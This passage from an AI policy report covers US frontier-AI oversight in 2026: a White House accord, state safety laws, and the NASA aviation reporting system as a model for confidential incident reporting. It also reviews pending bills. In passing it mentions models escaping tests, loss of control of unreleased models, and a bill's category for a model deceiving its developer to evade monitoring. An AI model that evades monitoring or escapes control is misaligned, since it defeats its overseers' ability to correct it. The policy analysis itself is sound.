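| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
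| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has or has not hired an auditor by New Year. They are less helpful on substance, because the companies will write the minimum standards themselves and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also only "will aim" to meet the deadline for the board meeting, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would keep their commitments.

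The task force's membership may matter more than its deadlines. Michael wrote the memo that justified excluding Anthropic, and he attended the December meeting as a vice chair. Ferguson, also a vice chair, runs an agency that can sue a company for breaking a public promise. A developer that tells the task force about a failed audit is telling people who could punish it and haven't promised not to. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, the developer now addresses the tester and the punisher together. That could keep its story consistent, but it also gives the developer a reason to commission a narrow audit that is unlikely to find anything embarrassing.

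### State laws with penalties

Three states have gone further by passing laws that cover the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Fines or audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
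| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Submit to annual independent audits | First audits due from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The fine alone will not deter these developers. A state's finding that a company broke its own published framework could do more damage, because customers, investors and plaintiffs could use it.

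California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but largely lets the developer decide how demanding that framework is. Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. California therefore could not fine Anthropic when, two months later, it dropped that policy's promise to pause. If other developers also put modest promises in their legal frameworks and keep ambitious ones voluntary, the laws will enforce only the modest ones.

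A company that falls out with the White House can abandon the accord's audits but not Illinois's. Illinois will still require developers to hire an auditor if the accord collapses. Its audits start a year later than the accord's should, so if the accord works, auditors will already have some experience.

The administration wants to remove some state laws. It ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones for a Justice Department task force to challenge in court, and to tie broadband funding to states' AI rules, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). By April, Commerce had missed its deadline. Unless Congress or a court overrides them, the state duties do not depend on any federal agency's goodwill.

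### When the customer objects

If a customer breaks the terms of a contract, the supplier's obvious remedy is to leave. OpenAI pointed out that it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon violated the terms. But the September ruling by the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude a company over restrictions on how its model could be used, so a supplier that withdraws during a dispute has to consider whether it will be excluded too. That makes the threat to leave less credible, except from a company that can afford to lose the government's business.

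Limits that depend on the developer's own actions are harder for the customer to remove. OpenAI's safeguards will stay in place as long as OpenAI runs the system and refuses to change them. Google has reportedly agreed to change its settings on request, so its safeguards would probably be among the first removed in a dispute. Anthropic kept its two restrictions by accepting exclusion, but that left it with no say over how the Pentagon uses other companies' models.

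The accord has survived one such dispute, in the sense that Anthropic signed it four days after losing in court to the Pentagon and was still attending meetings about it in December. This was a fairly easy test, because the accord requires nothing that the Pentagon opposes. A harder test would come if an auditor concluded that a model was unsafe for a use the military wanted.

State law would help only a little in that case. The Pentagon cannot excuse a developer from reporting an incident to California or from hiring an auditor under Illinois law. But these duties to report, publish and submit to checks do not stop a developer from selling a model for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Limits on those two uses still depend on federal law and on what each company is willing to refuse.

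## Safety reporting kept apart from enforcement, in aviation and in AI proposals

When a frontier developer reports one of its own failures to the government, the recipient can usually punish the developer or pass the report to someone who can. American aviation had the same problem in the 1970s. Pilots now report their own mistakes to NASA, which does aviation research but cannot fine them or suspend their licences. The AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would create an agency like the FAA, the aviation regulator, but none of their sponsors has announced a body to play NASA's role.

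### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could safely descend to 1,800 feet. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. According to NASA, other United pilots heard about the danger and the FAA knew of it too, but nobody had a reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines.

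The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, recommended that the FAA set up a system for reporting incidents. The FAA started one in spring 1975 and promised not to punish people who used it, but few did. According to Aero Crew News' *NASA’s ASRS*, pilots saw using it as "confessing a crime to the police", no matter how often the FAA repeated its promise.

The FAA then asked NASA to act as a go-between. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, explains that the FAA wanted an organisation with no power to regulate or enforce. The arrangement also appealed to NASA because the reports would give its researchers a steady supply of data on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA agreed to pay for it, so NASA has always depended on the FAA for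 the system's budget.

### What happens to a report

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes an incident on a form, which has a detachable strip for the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts look for urgent hazards and may call the person with questions.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details. It dates the strip and sends it back to the reporter as a receipt.
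4. If the hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or to whoever else can fix it. It also adds reports to a public database and publishes lessons from them in a newsletter.

The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that would reveal who was involved, and NASA may not provide it. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports as evidence against pilots. But the FAA can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere, such as radar records. If it concludes that a pilot broke a rule and the pilot produces the strip, the FAA records the violation but waives the fine or suspension.

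This protection applies only if the pilot filed the report within ten days of the incident, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no violation in the previous five years. The programme excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names attached.

The waiver gives pilots a reason to report even when they suspect the FAA already knows. Flying's *ASRS* describes the programme as more than a possible amnesty, because operators and the FAA can learn from the mistakes pilots report. But a pilot may well file only for the amnesty, and the information is just as useful.

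According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the number of reports grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots. The annual total has since passed 100,000 in some years. NASA says the programme has never revealed a reporter's identity. NASA is judging its own record, but a known leak would probably have discouraged pilots from reporting, and the number of reports kept growing.

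ASRS reports cannot show how often something goes wrong, only the minimum number of times it did. If 100 pilots report landing on the wrong runway one year and 200 do the next, the mistake may have become twice as common, or pilots may have become twice as willing to admit it. Airlines must tell the NTSB about accidents and some serious incidents, but the United States lacks a broad mandatory scheme like those in Britain and the European Union, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, and ASRS fills part of that gap.

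### When companies report themselves

Unlike an individual pilot, a company deciding whether to report its own violation has lawyers and shareholders to consider. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy is therefore a closer comparison for AI developers. Under the policy, a company that finds and reports its own violation of environmental law can have some penalties reduced or waived if it agrees to keep policing itself.

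In *Coerced Confessions*, Toffel (2008) and the legal scholar Jodi Short used data on facilities that used the policy to study what made them more likely to disclose violations. Facilities disclosed more often if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. Immunity makes disclosure less risky, and an inspection makes it seem more likely that a hidden violation will come out anyway. The study links each factor to more disclosure but doesn't prove that both are needed.

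*Corporate self policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, and concluded that the EPA could do relatively little to encourage it. The paper compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy but whose violations came to light in the same period.

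The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Inspectors catch many violators, so a comparison group of companies with known violations probably included an unusual number that had been inspected. That would hide some of the effect of inspections on disclosure. Even so, the evidence that inspections encourage companies to disclose violations is less settled than *Coerced Confessions* alone suggests.

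The 551-company study also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they tended to disclose paperwork failures rather than illegal emissions or permit breaches. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico had noticed a similar pattern in 2004 and suggested that confessing to a serious violation was not in a company's interest. An AI safe harbour could fail in the same way, by collecting many reports of late paperwork and few of models escaping control.

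Regulators may still learn something useful about a company from its disclosures. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that after companies disclosed violations, regulators inspected them less and the companies' compliance improved. These companies may have been better managed to begin with, but if so, the regulators were right to spend their time on other companies.

In later work, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short found that companies that promise to police themselves comply better, but only under certain conditions. Short and Toffel studied industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were less likely to keep them.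 By that measure, a commitment a developer makes shortly after an agency threatens it deserves less trust than one it makes unprompted, though both need checking.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA could make pilots a credible offer because it was the body most likely to punish them. No single agency can make developers the same offer, because a promise from CAISI would not bind the Pentagon, the FTC or the states. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, developers have no audience as private as the one NASA gave pilots.

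Removing names would also do little to protect a developer. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas hundreds of thousands of Americans hold pilot's licences, so a rival could often identify the company from a description of the model, the test and the date. NASA's method would work better for the companies' employees, who number in the thousands, but they would need protection from their employers as well as from the government.

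A pilot's report of a misread chart can go into a public database. But an account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help someone else design one, and a full explanation of why a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it. A reporting system for AI would need at least two versions of many reports, a complete one for a few officials with security clearances and a general one for other developers. Someone would have to decide what to remove from the general version, and a company would have an interest in removing too much.

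Finding a host would be difficult too. The NSA can protect secrets, but it is also a customer that might want to use a dangerous ability instead of limiting it. CAISI has fewer conflicts, but it belongs to the department that took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June, and its staff now report informally to the White House. NASA also answers to the president, but pilots trust it partly because it has kept their secrets for fifty years. A new AI office would have no such record.

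A developer's failures are also harder to call accidental. A pilot who descends too early usually made a mistake and was in as much danger as the passengers. A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems may not have intended the break-in, but may have chosen to run the test despite staff warnings. ASRS protection covers only inadvertent violations. If an AI programme had the same rule, companies would argue over it in the most serious cases, when officials most needed the facts.

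Some of the benefits would carry over to AI. Several developers' models broke out of tests during 2026, so an early warning from one company might have helped the others. Rivals that share information may worry about antitrust law, which the 2015 information-sharing act addresses only for cyber threats. Gold reported in September that senators were trying to create an exemption for AI (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). An exemption would remove one obstacle to sharing among developers, but it would not remove their fear of telling the government.

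### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major frontier AI bills before it and had passed none. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, an earlier draft from two of the same legislators, described in June in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), proposed overriding state laws for three years.

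**FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out the reporting system in the most detail. A developer would have 72 hours to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

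- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

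If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The biggest spenders on AI would also send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they were using internally. Outsiders currently learn very little about those models.

The Under Secretary would have to restrict the reports to staff with "a specific need to know", but any state attorney general could opt in to receive them. Those who did could sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Such a suit would cover only the failure to report, but the reporting section does not bar a state from using a report as a lead in another case, such as a consumer protection suit like those against OpenAI. A developer's lawyers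 would have to assume that dozens of potential plaintiffs might read anything the developer sent to Commerce.

The July text gives the public a confidential channel for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could use it, but that the bill would not protect their jobs if their employer found out. That matters because anonymity works better for employees than for companies.

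Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations to examine developers, instead of having the government do all the testing. Hashim and colleagues compare the bill to what the Trump administration was already doing informally. Under a written licensing law, developers would at least know which office could refuse approval, but that office would also have a severe punishment to use against a developer whose disclosures worried it.

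Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, which made this the only bipartisan bill of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest bill because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities.

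The draft would therefore turn CAISI from a testing centre that depends on goodwill into a regulator. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, so a company that reported such an action might be providing evidence for a lawsuit against itself. But on-site evaluators might discover the incident anyway, and *Coerced Confessions* associated that kind of pressure with more disclosure.

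Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that *Politico* published in October. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

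Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. The company had a commercial interest in a high threshold. But officials had also restricted its products twice in a year on disputed grounds, and a narrow, written test would make a third restriction harder to justify.

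The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a narrower bill introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Nathaniel Moran, deals only with reporting. It would require some developers to report to the Commerce Secretary. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, the reports would cover dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents.

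| Proposal | Who would receive the information | Who could act against the developer | Effect on the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce, the US Attorney General and those state attorneys general | Could not restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk; could still decline to buy it |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce regulator and independent verifiers | Commerce, by refusing approval | Approval would not oblige it to buy a model |
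| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce, including evaluators inside the company | Commerce; people harmed by a model could seek damages | Meeting the standards would not oblige it to buy a model |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, then Commerce if a risk is imminent | The government, if the danger passes the threshold | The threshold limits blocking a model, not choosing a supplier |

### Whether a Commerce regulator could bind the Pentagon

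The FRONTIER Act comes closest to settling conflicts between agencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July text from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a frontier model for that reason, so the Pentagon and the White House could not issue rival orders.

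The clause would probably not have prevented the blacklisting of Anthropic. Hegseth excluded the company because he considered it an unreliable supplier, and the Pentagon never claimed that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe. The Commerce Department's June order rested on export controls, which officials could also defend on other grounds. An agency could avoid the new limits simply by giving a different reason.

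The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the military lawfully used a model in an operation that killed more than 50 people, the operation would not count under that definition. The Pentagon could reasonably insist on this exclusion, because it keeps Commerce from supervising military operations. But it also means that the bill mostly doesn't cover the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

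Commerce might learn more about military models, however. A developer that released a model under conditions of secrecy could delay publishing its safety report but would have to send it to the Under Secretary by the time of the release, so a civilian office would have information about a model unknown to the public.

### What a safe harbour would need

FRONTIER's July summary includes confidentiality for developers' trade secrets but no immunity for what they report. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promoted its penalties and emergency powers, and did not mention immunity either. Many safety groups would be wary of offering immunity. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups wanted binding rules and mandatory independent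 audits.

Mandatory reporting and a safe harbour can work together, as they do in aviation. Airlines must report crashes, and a pilot who nearly causes one can report it to NASA under the safe harbour. An AI law could require developers to report serious incidents and penalise failure to do so, while protecting reports of near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about. Like ASRS, the safe harbour could exclude deliberate violations and allow punishment based on evidence from other sources. People harmed by a model could still sue.

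The protection would have to cover every agency that might punish the developer. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who filed a report, and an AI law could put the same restriction on the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the export-control bureau. States would be harder to cover, because a federal promise that no state attorney general will use a report against a developer would partly override state law. The sponsors of the main bills had just given up overriding stronger state laws. They could instead let a state receive the reports only if it agreed not to use them as evidence, which would be a small change to FRONTIER's opt-in.

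Congress would also have to define what developers must report. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident under a law on cyberattacks that Congress passed in 2022. A company that cannot tell whether an event qualifies may report everything, which makes the serious cases harder to find, or wait for its lawyers to decide.

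### Objections to a single regulator

A single regulator might come to depend on the companies it oversees. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised one proposed framework because CAISI would develop its tests together with the firms that would take them. CAISI may have little choice, since those firms employ many of the people who understand the models. To address this, FRONTIER would license verification organisations that must prove their independence from the industry and disclose their funding, with a yearly review by the GAO. Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, though a lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

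If only one office is looking, it may also miss a problem that nobody else will catch. Landau's argument for backup systems applies to this risk. FRONTIER and MONITOR would use several verifiers, which would provide some backup if the verifiers' tests differ. State laws could provide more. Maloy defended SAFE AI partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to add safeguards.

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued instead that a federal law should replace state rules because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Research by Kalmenovitz and colleagues partly supports this, but they blamed inconsistent requirements more than duplicate ones. States could remove much of the cost by sharing one definition of an incident and one reporting form, while keeping their own penalties and audits.

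Political control may be the most serious objection, given how the administration treated CAISI in 2026. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who receives the reports, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticised how little the bill does to establish the office. A secretary could fill the office with loyalists or leave it nearly empty. The bill does limit emergency orders. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. Courts could then review it.

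Those safeguards protect a developer from an unjustified shutdown. They would not help much if an official quietly passed the developer's incident report to a colleague at the Pentagon, because there would be no order to challenge. Aviation has one main safety regulator, but pilots send their reports to a separate agency, so Congress could create a single AI regulator and have developers report incidents elsewhere.

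Any of these bills would take time. Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after it passed, and bills that the current Congress does not pass will expire in early January. The FAA and NASA moved faster in the 1970s because they needed only an agreement between themselves, and ASRS opened eight months after they signed it. The White House could arrange something similar for AI and order federal agencies to respect it. But a later president could cancel that order, and the order would not stop a state attorney general from demanding the same files.
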